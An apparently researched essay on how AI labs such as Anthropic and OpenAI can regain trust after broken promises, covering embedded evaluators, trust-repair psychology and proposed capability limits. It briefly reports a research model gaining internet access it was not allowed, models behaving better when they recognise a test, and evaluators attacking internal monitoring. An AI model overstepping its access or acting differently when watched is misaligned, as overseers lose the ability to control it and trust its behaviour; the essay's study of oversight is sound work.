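The philosopher Onora O'Neill gave a more general reason for this attitude. In her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and often since, she argued that societies are wrong to make rebuilding trust a goal in itself. More trust doesn't help if it goes to people who don't deserve it, such as the fraudster Bernard Madoff. In her view, the aim should be well-placed trust, where people rely only on those who are trustworthy. To do that, they need usable evidence of whether a particular party is honest, competent and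 reliable in a particular matter.

By this standard, a lab that has broken a promise shouldn't try to win back trust. An apology might lead people to trust Anthropic more without making the company more trustworthy, which would leave the public worse off. A dated log of the company's safety tests would help people even if they trusted Anthropic less after reading it.

O'Neill supported outside checks but did not think they could replace trust altogether. Much of her 2002 lectures attacked the targets and audits that British governments had imposed on hospitals, schools and universities, which she thought made professionals focus on meeting targets instead of serving their patients and pupils. She doubted that openness alone would help, since people who expect their words to be made public may write less candidly. She also held that checking never removes the need for trust, because somebody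 has to trust the checkers. She preferred what she called intelligent accountability, in which independent people with enough time and experience judge the work and report on it in terms others can follow.

### What companies disclose about themselves

Most checking of AI companies still relies on published indicators of the kind O'Neill distrusted. In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 companies to sign eight voluntary commitments on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments. The researchers used the wording of the commitments to draw up 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reported its models' limitations or had a program to detect insider threats. They then searched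 what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each indicator they found enough evidence it had met. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on securing their model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief could copy to obtain the model. They averaged 17% there, and eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

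A zero meant only that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. They acknowledged that a company may have good security and good reasons not to disclose it, and that the commitment on model weights made little sense for signatories that mostly did not develop models. High scores are hard to interpret too. One indicator was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and OpenAI could satisfy it by publishing papers even while Jan Leike's team struggled to get computing power. Establishing that a company did some safety research is much easier than establishing that it did as much as it had promised.

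In describing how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic states publicly that it protects its models with two-party controls, checks on each user's access, and multifactor authentication. Outsiders could hold this claim against the company after a theft, but they can't tell whether the controls work. Wang and colleagues also could not determine whether the White House commitments had led companies to do anything they wouldn't have done anyway. They recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and suggested that companies report on their progress after six months.

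Outsiders can easily see when a company fails to publish something it promised. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised the White House that it would publish such information about significant new models, and at a 2024 summit in Seoul it had promised to be open about how it managed severe risks. Google called the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments, signing an open letter organized by the campaign group PauseAI. Google answered that it was honoring the commitments and that its models went through rigorous safety checks.

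Anyone could confirm the delay by checking the dates. But the lawmakers couldn't tell whether Google had tested the model thoroughly and been slow to write up the results, or had released it before finishing the tests, which would have been far more serious. Since the commitments were voluntary, the lawmakers could complain but couldn't enforce them.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside organizations have also tested models directly, usually shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests miss a great deal. A lab may use a model internally long before selling it, and a misaligned model could do serious damage there. The danger also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of the model. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test. Apollo, which studies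 deception by AI systems, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators this access.

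Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company equipment, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. A Japanese journalist, 春夏冬 (2026), described the terms in detail in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models because, it says, evaluators also work with its competitors and might accidentally disclose something. METR can publish its analysis without permission. Anthropic can demand redactions within categories fixed in advance, and it alone decides whether a passage falls into one of them. METR may then tell the public whether it thinks the redactions were justified and how much it was able to see. Evaluators at the lowest of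 Anthropic's three levels of access need its approval to publish.

A contract binds the METR team, but no law requires Anthropic to have evaluators in the building. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objected that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote a month before the company published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but Anthropic can still withdraw access. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported that month that Anthropic had declined to let another evaluator, Britain's AI Security Institute, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, which concerned British officials. Anthropic's page about voluntary commitments, last updated in July, listed the institute among the independent organizations that had tested its models.

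In OpenAI's version, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each investigate an agreed subject. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Because these are short pilots, OpenAI can end its relationship with an assessor by not renewing the pilot.

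Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the program did not amount to employee-level access. On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's warning that the restrictions might keep it from reaching a definite finding. Apollo had insisted on the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. That right has already proved useful, because without it people might have mistaken a vague result in the spring for reassurance.

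### Trusting the evaluator

METR's reviews of Anthropic provide the best evidence for putting evaluators inside AI companies. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the danger of models automating AI research, and expected the company to revise its report. In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of the risk from misaligned models. It agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and only a little to Anthropic's safeguards or training. Reading the private version of the company's report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. As 春夏冬 notes, Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review under the terms then in force, but did neither.

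Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares what the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report said about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In the public version, Anthropic said the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Because the public statement wasn't false, even careful outside readers couldn't have learned from it how close to 2 the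 company thought the speedup was.

METR's own investigation of the same subject shows how much readers still have to take on trust. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, a wider power than the one it described in October.

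METR had the right to disclose the redactions and listed the important evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they must now trust METR, instead of Anthropic, about what that evidence implies.

Gyges doubts that METR deserves trust. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to step aside. METR also helped develop the idea of scaling policies, so it has a professional interest in their success.

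METR could survive without payment from Anthropic, but it could not do this work without the access Anthropic provides. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, though it used free tokens (credit for running the company's models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It had also raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to METR's *Updates*, although donors can bring ties of their own. The consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic has also engaged as an evaluator, depends on Anthropic for both access and money, because Anthropic pays it directly for that work. Anthropic says that a pooled fund or a government should eventually pay evaluators, but neither source of money exists yet.

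METR's criticisms suggest that needing access has not silenced it. But none of its published findings has required Anthropic to give up a product, so nobody knows whether METR would publish a finding that a profitable model was too dangerous to use if doing so might end its access, or how Anthropic would respond.

Independent evaluators also need skill and comparable methods, Hugging Face policy chief Irene Solaiman argued at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that an evaluator who tests only a model may miss what it can do when other software lets it act as an agent.

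### Claims that no evaluator can check

Evaluators are most useful for checking what a company has done or is doing. Someone with access can confirm that a test took place or compare a private report with its public version. An evaluator with access to OpenAI's records could have determined how much computing power the superalignment team received. Evaluators can also attack a safeguard to see whether it works. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI in October with a colleague from Redwood Research, a safety research group. According to METR, both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

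Access helps less with forecasts. METR's staff saw much of the same data as Anthropic's researchers, and both remained very uncertain about how to interpret it. A lawmaker who wants to know whether AI research will soon be largely automated will get only a guess from METR, though a better-informed one than a company selling the product would give.

Intentions are even harder to check. No document can establish what Anthropic will do if it finds a serious danger in a model while a rival is a month behind. An evaluator could read every message about the scaling policy and correctly report that the company's leaders mean to keep it. But they may well have meant to keep the 2023 version too, and they changed their minds when circumstances changed. The public can stop depending on a company's intentions only if someone else has the power to decide. Bank examiners are backed by a regulator that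 can restrict what a bank does, whereas METR can only publish its work and hope that someone with more power reads it.

A law could give evaluators that backing, but the lawmakers writing it would still have to trust someone's advice. They would need to decide what evaluators may see, which findings should stop a release, and who counts as independent. The leaked draft of Anthropic's federal bill would have let evaluators work without a license. METR's president gave written testimony to the Senate in September, and Apollo's chief executive has spoken there too, so lawmakers no longer hear only from the labs. But evaluators also have an interest in the outcome, since a law requiring companies to admit them would increase demand for their work. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and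 independence. Officials who read it will have to decide how far to trust a company's advice on how others should inspect it.

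## Is trust lost faster than it is regained?

Anthropic and OpenAI are both asking officials to rely on them after breaking promises to the people who follow them most closely. The harm to the companies depends partly on how long people hold a broken promise against them. Writers on risk often assume that people do so for a very long time, based on the asymmetry principle, the claim that trust is easier to destroy than to create. They usually cite a survey about a nuclear power plant.

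### The nuclear plant survey

In the early 1990s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked roughly 100 people to imagine a nuclear plant in their community. The researchers presented 45 invented news events, some good, such as careful training of employees, and others bad, such as poor record keeping. Participants said whether each event would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much. They rated each event as though it were the only one, according to the archived survey record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998).

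Bad news affected trust much more than good news did. Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, concluded that trust usually grows slowly but "can be destroyed in an instant by a single mishap or mistake". He had counted only the most extreme answers. Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, averaged all the answers in his data, on the full scale from −7 to +7, and found that the average bad event lowered trust by 4.73 points and the average good one raised it by 3.07. Bad news therefore had about one and a half times the effect of good news, which is a large gap but not large enough to show that a single mistake destroys trust in an instant.

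Of the events, falsified records damaged trust most, followed by employees being drunk on the job. Giving a local board the authority to close the plant raised trust most, and having a government inspector on site also raised it substantially. Contributing to local charities barely helped. These results are encouraging for labs that admit embedded evaluators, though no AI lab has yet given an outside board the power to shut it down.

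Slovic did not match the good events with bad ones of the same size, so part of the gap may come from his choice of examples. His survey also couldn't measure recovery, because participants treated each event as the only one and so never lost trust in the plant and then regained it. The survey supports the claim that one piece of bad news outweighs one piece of good news, but people often cite it for the different claim that a reputation takes years to mend.

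Slovic argued that trust is lost faster than it is gained partly because people can notice and remember a definite event, such as an accident or a lie, whereas a day of safe operation at a plant leaves nothing to report. AI labs have the same problem. If Anthropic's safeguards prevent an attack, there may be no event for a senator to hear about.

### What people believed beforehand

Nuclear power was unpopular, so Slovic's participants may have given more weight to bad news because it agreed with what they already thought. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues tested this in two surveys about the nuclear and food industries (*New Information and Social Trust*, 2002). People who distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after hearing news about it, whether the news was good or bad. In the nuclear survey, they also judged bad news more informative than good news, and rated it more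 informative than people who trusted the industry did. Existing trust and distrust both tended to persist after new information.

In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) studied trust and genetically modified food in Britain, where most people opposed the technology. Overall, their 396 respondents gave more weight to bad events than to good ones, as Slovic's had. But those with clear views for or against the technology interpreted events to fit those views. People in the middle still gave more weight to bad events, so prior attitudes could not explain the whole asymmetry.

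Eiser and White describe an experiment in which researchers attributed the same six good and six bad events either to nuclear power or to pharmaceuticals, which participants viewed more favorably. The bad events had the larger effect when attributed to nuclear power, while the good events did when attributed to pharmaceuticals. The same researchers found a similar reversal between food colorings, which people tended to dislike, and vitamins.

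Even a disaster can change opinions less than one would expect. Eiser and other colleagues happened to survey people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterward. Opposition had grown only modestly, and people's views before the accident were the best predictor of their views after it.

These results suggest that how much trust an AI lab loses by breaking a promise depends heavily on the audience. People who already admire the lab will tend to excuse the broken promise, and its enemies have little trust to withdraw. The asymmetry between losing and regaining trust should be clearest among people who are undecided about AI companies, including many lawmakers. A lab therefore risks losing the most trust among the people it most needs to persuade.

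### What an act reveals

Eiser and White also noticed that some of Slovic's events were single incidents, while others were policies that would govern the plant's behavior repeatedly. In their second study, with fewer than forty participants, the asymmetry disappeared for policies. A good policy raised trust by 1.69 points on a scale from −3 to +3, and a bad one lowered it by 1.68. The asymmetry remained for single incidents, where a good one raised trust by 0.83 points and a bad one lowered it by 1.55.

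Eiser and White attributed the greater effect of policies to diagnosticity, or how much a piece of information helps people decide what kind of organization they are dealing with. They meant mainly that a policy covers more behavior than an incident does. But the idea also applies to acts that separate sincere organizations from insincere ones. Suppose an audience is 70% sure that a lab is sincere about safety, and the lab then breaks a promise. The audience thinks that 10% of sincere labs would have done this, and 50% of insincere ones. The standard rule for updating a belief, which also produced the figures for Sobel's friend and enemy, is

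$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{chance that a sincere lab does this}}{\text{chance that an insincere lab does this}}$$

The audience begins 70% confident that the lab is sincere, which is odds of 7 to 3. The broken promise divides those odds by five, which lowers the audience's confidence to about 32%.

Suppose the lab tries to recover by stating its commitment to safety. Almost any lab would do this. If 95% of sincere labs and 85% of insincere ones would, each statement multiplies the odds that the lab is sincere by only about 1.12, and the lab needs about 15 statements to get back to where it began. One expensive action that half of sincere labs would take, but only a tenth of insincere ones, would be enough to recover.

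| What the lab does | Sincere labs that would do it | Insincere labs that would do it | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a promise | 10% | 50% | 70% | 32% |
| Makes one safety statement | 95% | 85% | 32% | 34% |
| Makes 15 independent statements | 95% each | 85% each | 32% | 71% |
| Takes one costly action | 50% | 10% | 32% | 70% |

The figures are invented, but they show how trust can fall quickly and return slowly even if the audience judges good and bad news by the same rule. Trust returns slowly in this example because the statements reveal far less about the lab than the breach does. A lab can regain trust faster by choosing an act that reveals more.

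Fifteen statements is also optimistic unless each one is independent evidence. A lab with a press office can issue all fifteen as easily as one. If the audience believes that any lab willing to make the first statement would also make the rest, the audience learns nothing from the later ones and stays at 34%.

The calculation also helps explain how two people can agree on the facts, and even agree that Anthropic was right to drop its promise to pause, yet end up with very different levels of trust in the company. Holden Karnofsky argued, in effect, that a sincere lab would have rewritten the policy too, because the old one no longer served safety. Someone who agrees might think that 40% of sincere labs would have done so, compared with 50% of insincere ones, in which case their confidence that Anthropic is sincere would fall only from 70% to 65%. Oliver Habryka also thought Anthropic was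 right to abandon the policy, but he had heard employees describe it as binding, so he learned more from the change about how far to rely on the company's assurances.

The example leaves out the stubbornness that Cvetkovich and colleagues found. It assumes that everyone agrees on the percentages, but people who distrust a lab may also interpret its later conduct differently. They might decide that an expensive act was a publicity stunt and that insincere labs would do it as often as sincere ones. The act would then fail to win back the people it was meant to persuade.

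*Vulnerability or resilience?* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023) suggests that it also matters whether people experience a betrayal or read about one. In one experiment, Chinese students could take a safe 10 yuan or trust a partner, who would either split 30 yuan evenly or keep 22 and leave them 8. (The partner was really a computer.) Students' willingness to take the risk fell by 1.32 points on a nine-point scale after a partner betrayed them and rose by 0.40 after a partner treated them fairly. In a separate study, where students decided from descriptions, good and bad information had about the same effect.

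The first result barely reached statistical significance, with about 35 students in each group, so it needs to be replicated. If it is right, people who took jobs at Anthropic or defended it to friends because of its promises should have lost trust faster than people who read about version 3.0 in a newspaper. A congressional aide with no personal history with the company might be easier to win back than a disappointed supporter.

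Some mistakes even raise trust. In another study that Eiser and White report, participants read about nuclear plant managers who had judged a danger rightly or wrongly and had either been open about it or kept quiet. Trust rose more when managers shut the plant and warned residents because of what turned out to be a faulty alarm than when they openly dealt with a real danger. Trust suffered limited harm when managers missed a danger and admitted it, and severe harm only when they both missed a danger and concealed it.

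This study suggests that one honest false alarm may raise a safety advocate's credibility, because it shows that the advocate leans toward caution when unsure. Advocates often worry that a false alarm will ruin their credibility. But the participants judged only single incidents, and Eiser and White had not yet tested the effect of several false alarms. They point out that the boy who cried wolf was believed at first. The plant's managers also lost business by shutting it down, whereas a lab that raises an alarm about its own model may attract customers, so an observer has less reason to take the alarm as a sign of caution.

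### Averaging the record

A simpler explanation for slow recovery doesn't involve sincerity. People might judge an organization by the share of its acts that have been good. If a lab does 20 good things and then five bad ones, its share falls from 100% to 80%. Five more good acts raise it only to 83%, and it would take 75 good acts in a row after the bad ones to reach 95%. The longer the record, the less one more good act can change it. Because each act counts equally, an act of repair that required a large sacrifice would restore no more trust than one that required little.

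*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment that seems at first to support the idea that trust is lost faster than it is regained. The researchers showed 89 people a field of blue and orange dots and asked what proportion was blue. Participants then saw a computer's estimate, revised their own, and learned the right answer. The researchers measured trust by how much of the gap between the two estimates people closed when they revised. Someone who first said 46%, saw the computer's estimate of 52% and settled on 49% had given its advice a weight of 0.5.

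The computer started out accurate, became much worse, and then became as accurate as before. The average weight people gave its advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and then recovered to 0.46, a little over half of the loss. Because they still trusted the computer less, they made less use of its good advice, and their final answers were worse than at the start, even though their own first guesses had improved slightly with practice.

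But the averaging in the title is between a person's own estimate and the computer's. Love and colleagues did not find that people average an adviser's whole record, and their suggested explanation for slow recovery is closer to diagnosticity. One wild guess gives people reason to doubt a computer they thought was precise, but one good guess tells them little about a computer they thought was erratic, since an erratic adviser is sometimes right.

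In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) tested the record-averaging idea more directly. They analyzed data from 240 students who classified ships with the help of an automated adviser and, after every attempt, estimated how likely the adviser was to be right next time. The adviser's accuracy changed without warning in most of the experiments. They compared several mathematical models of how each student learned, including one that gave equal weight to everything the adviser had done. Among the students whose answers clearly favored one model, the equal-weight model was the best for between 0% and 9%, depending on the experimental condition.

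The model that did best overall gave more weight to recent events. In its simplest form, a person moves their estimate some fraction of the way toward each new result. If that fraction is a fifth, the estimate for the lab with 20 good acts falls from 100% to 33% after five bad ones and climbs back to 78% after five good ones. The lab loses far more trust than under equal weighting, but it regains about two thirds of the loss instead of a sixth. In the version that fitted best, people normally learn slowly but learn fast when the adviser seems to have changed.

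Learning about a company is very different from learning about a ship-spotting program. The students saw the right answer each time, had no reason to suspect the program of pretending, and got more than a hundred chances to learn. A lab may face one real test of its promises every few years, so people will never have a long record to average and have to judge what each act reveals. If people judged labs the way the students judged the program, a breach would hurt trust badly for a while, and ordinary good behavior would repair most of the damage.

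### Apology, denial and deception

Research on regaining trust finds that the best response to a breach depends on the kind of failure. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues had participants assess a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return in an earlier job. In some versions the candidate had not known the rules well enough (a failure of competence), and in others the candidate had broken them on purpose (a failure of integrity). Apologizing worked better than denying responsibility when the failure was one of competence, but denial worked better when it was one of integrity.

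The usual explanation is that admitting a mistake is weak evidence of incompetence, because competent people make mistakes too, while admitting to cheating is strong evidence of dishonesty, even with a sincere apology, because honest people seldom cheat. Kim and colleagues also found that denial worked only until evidence of guilt appeared, after which candidates who had apologized did better than those who had denied the accusation.

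Sam Altman's response to the row over OpenAI's exit agreements shows how a denial can make trust harder to regain. He said he hadn't known about the clause on vested equity, but documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel that equity then came out with his signature on them. The signature doesn't prove that he had read the clause. But his denial shifted the argument from a harsh contract to whether he was telling the truth, which is much harder to settle with an apology.

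Deception makes trust even harder to regain. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow had people play repeated rounds of a game in which they could entrust money to a partner. When the partner kept the money for a few rounds and then behaved well consistently, players came to trust the partner again, and they did so faster if the partner promised to change. When the partner had also lied about what they would do, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and consistent good behavior. The selfish acts were the same in both cases, so the lie accounted for the lasting damage.

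This gives AI labs a strong reason to announce a change of policy before acting on it. Anthropic appears to have done so when it dropped its promise to pause, so audiences that react like the players in this game should eventually forgive it if it behaves well afterward. The more dangerous accusation is that Anthropic let people keep relying on the old wording after staff had begun discussing its replacement, because that would count as deception.

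More recent experiments also find that trust can be repaired but tends not to recover fully. Maliqi, Lalot and Quiamzade (2025), in *Of first impressions, shattered trust, and apology*, showed 204 Swiss employees a video of a job interview. The candidate had once sent a confidential email to an entire department. In one version she apologized, and in the other she denied the charge and blamed her supervisor's instructions. Participants then learned that she had helped keep a local volleyball club going. This news raised trust in her about equally in both versions, although the researchers had expected it to help more when she had apologized. Participants still trusted her less when she had denied the charge.

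In *The paradoxical decline and growth of trust*, another study using money games, players sent their partner about 21 units less right after a betrayal and about 11 more once the partner began to cooperate again. They then added a little over one unit each round. At that pace, they would have needed about nine more rounds to reach the level the researchers would have expected without a betrayal. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, participants' trust in a drone fell from 4.45 to 2.73 after it gave them wrong advice, then rose to 3.29, regaining about a third of the loss. They trusted it more if it apologized or told them how uncertain it was.

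*Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found that players nearly always adjusted to how their partner behaved. But they learned less from that behavior if the researchers had told them at the start that the partner was untrustworthy. This is a problem for OpenAI and Anthropic, since many people first hear about them from their critics.

People may also start relying on someone again before they trust them again. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants worked with an AI system that made errors for a while and then stopped making them. Their performance and self-reported reliance on the system recovered, but their self-reported trust did not. A lawmaker might similarly keep using a lab's technical advice because nothing better is available, while believing less of what the lab says about itself. Most research on trust repair measures only reliance or only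 trust.

### OpenAI's pauses

After its safety leaders resigned in 2024, OpenAI mostly responded with reassurances, as the headline of Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) suggests. In 2026 it gave up training time. Axios reported on August 18 that the company was pausing some of its reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks. From September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and testing its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have.

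In a November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described what it had changed. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass one review before moving from research to staff use and another before release. In Eiser and White's terms, these changes are policies, so they should do more for trust than the pause alone if people believe the company will keep them.

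Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, because rivals could keep training while OpenAI didn't. But a pause can set a lab back without revealing much about its sincerity. Even a lab that cared nothing for the public would not want one of its models loose on the internet, where it might leak secrets or bring on lawsuits. If 80% of sincere labs and 50% of insincere ones would have paused in that situation, an audience that was 32% sure of OpenAI's sincerity would become 43% sure. That is a larger gain than a safety statement would achieve, but much less than full recovery.

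The pauses also do little to address what OpenAI's critics hold against it. A model's escape is mainly a failure of competence, and OpenAI stopped, admitted the problem and fixed it, roughly as the research on repairing trust would recommend. But the complaints about the superalignment team's computing power and the cap on investors' returns concern whether the company keeps its word, and a pause after an accident is little evidence of that. OpenAI could address the complaint about computing power much more easily by publishing an account of how much the team received, although this would help only if the account were favorable or came with an apology.

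A pause of less than two weeks also falls well short of the long, costly one that Zvi Mowshowitz said would change his mind about Anthropic. Still, OpenAI stopped work on its best models because of a safety problem. Seven months earlier, Anthropic had given up its general promise to pause for such problems. People who say that no frontier lab would ever pause now have to specify how long a pause must last to count.

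### The proposal for limits

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that wanting to keep people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin quotes their promise that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control of its future.

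They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model has a perplexity of ten if, on average, it is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Better models have lower scores. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure about a week earlier, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). He had suggested basing the limits only partly on perplexity, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

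Reactions so far are few and mixed. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the proposal a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" in a short commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026). Constantin pointed out that OpenAI had not said where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

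Anthropic took the idea more seriously. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, published the company's perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that labs could easily game it. Limits based on it would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A proposal for joint limits needs rivals to believe in it, and Kaplan's objection to the metric is more useful for that than an attack on OpenAI's motives.

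The proposal is weak evidence of sincerity, though. It commits OpenAI to almost nothing until other labs agree, and an insincere lab could make the same offer expecting that they never would. The idea is also not entirely new. While Ilya Sutskever was still at the company, he, Altman and Brockman had already said that the public should decide democratically on the limits and goals of very powerful AI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. People who heard this before OpenAI disbanded Sutskever's team have some reason to discount the same idea now.

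OpenAI has a good argument for making the limits collective, the same one Anthropic gave when it dropped its promise to pause. But OpenAI could have made its offer more believable without stopping alone permanently. It could have named a first threshold, said who would check its compliance, and promised to respect that threshold for a fixed period while it tried to persuade the others. An insincere lab would be much less willing to do that. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms persuaded some skeptics for a similar reason.

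### What data would settle the question

Nobody has tested the asymmetry principle on an AI lab over time. To do so, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same labs every month or two, starting before a breach, because they can't measure afterward how much people trusted a lab before it. The panel should include congressional staff, AI researchers, and members of the public, since the studies of prior attitudes imply that these groups will react differently. Anthropic's regular Risk Reports and the results of OpenAI's outside assessments, due in 2027, would let researchers study reactions to some good and bad news without waiting for a scandal.

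The survey should also ask how likely a sincere lab would be to act as this one did, and how likely an insincere lab would be to do the same. If diagnosticity explains the asymmetry, those answers should predict how much each person's trust changes, and good and bad acts that people consider equally revealing should change trust by the same amount. If bad acts still change it more, people have a real bias toward bad news. If trust hardly changes whatever people answer, it depends mostly on their earlier attitudes.

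An experiment could separate the effect of a financial sacrifice on regaining trust from the effect of time. Researchers would tell all participants about a lab that broke a promise. Some participants would then read a series of safety statements, some would read that the lab gave up a profitable release, and others would read only that a year passed without incident. The researchers should question everyone again a month later. They should also offer a choice with consequences, such as whether to spend time or money checking the lab's next risk estimate with a second source. Participants who say they have forgiven the lab but still choose to check its estimate have not regained their trust in it.

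## Does perceived hypocrisy weaken a safety message?

The heads of several frontier labs say that AI could cause a catastrophe while their companies keep building it, and people outside the field notice. Respondents in Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) read Elon Musk's description of AI as "a fundamental existential risk for human civilization." When asked, most said they did not trust him to manage the risk, and several pointed out, unprompted, that he was building the technology he was warning about.

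People who see Musk as a hypocrite might decide that he exaggerates the danger of AI, or they might believe his warnings but not want him in charge of the technology. The first reaction weakens the case for AI safety laws, but the second probably strengthens it, because people who fear a technology and distrust its makers have good reason to want a regulator. Much of the research on hypocrisy measures only how people judge the speaker, so it is easy to overstate the damage to the message.

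### Inconsistency, broken promises and hypocrisy

A lab that warns about an AI race while taking part in it is inconsistent, but it breaks a promise only if it invited people to rely on it to behave differently. Whether it seems hypocritical depends on how an audience explains the inconsistency. *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy* (Effron, O'Connor and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on people and organizations that say one thing and do another. It concludes that audiences see hypocrisy when they think someone has claimed an unearned moral benefit, such as a virtuous image, other people's trust, or the right to tell others how to behave.

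Even a sincere person can be a hypocrite under this definition. Effron and colleagues cite a study in which 75% of students called a tattooed parent hypocritical for forbidding her daughter to get a tattoo. Few people would doubt that the parent meant it, but the students blamed her for claiming an authority she had given up by getting a tattoo herself.

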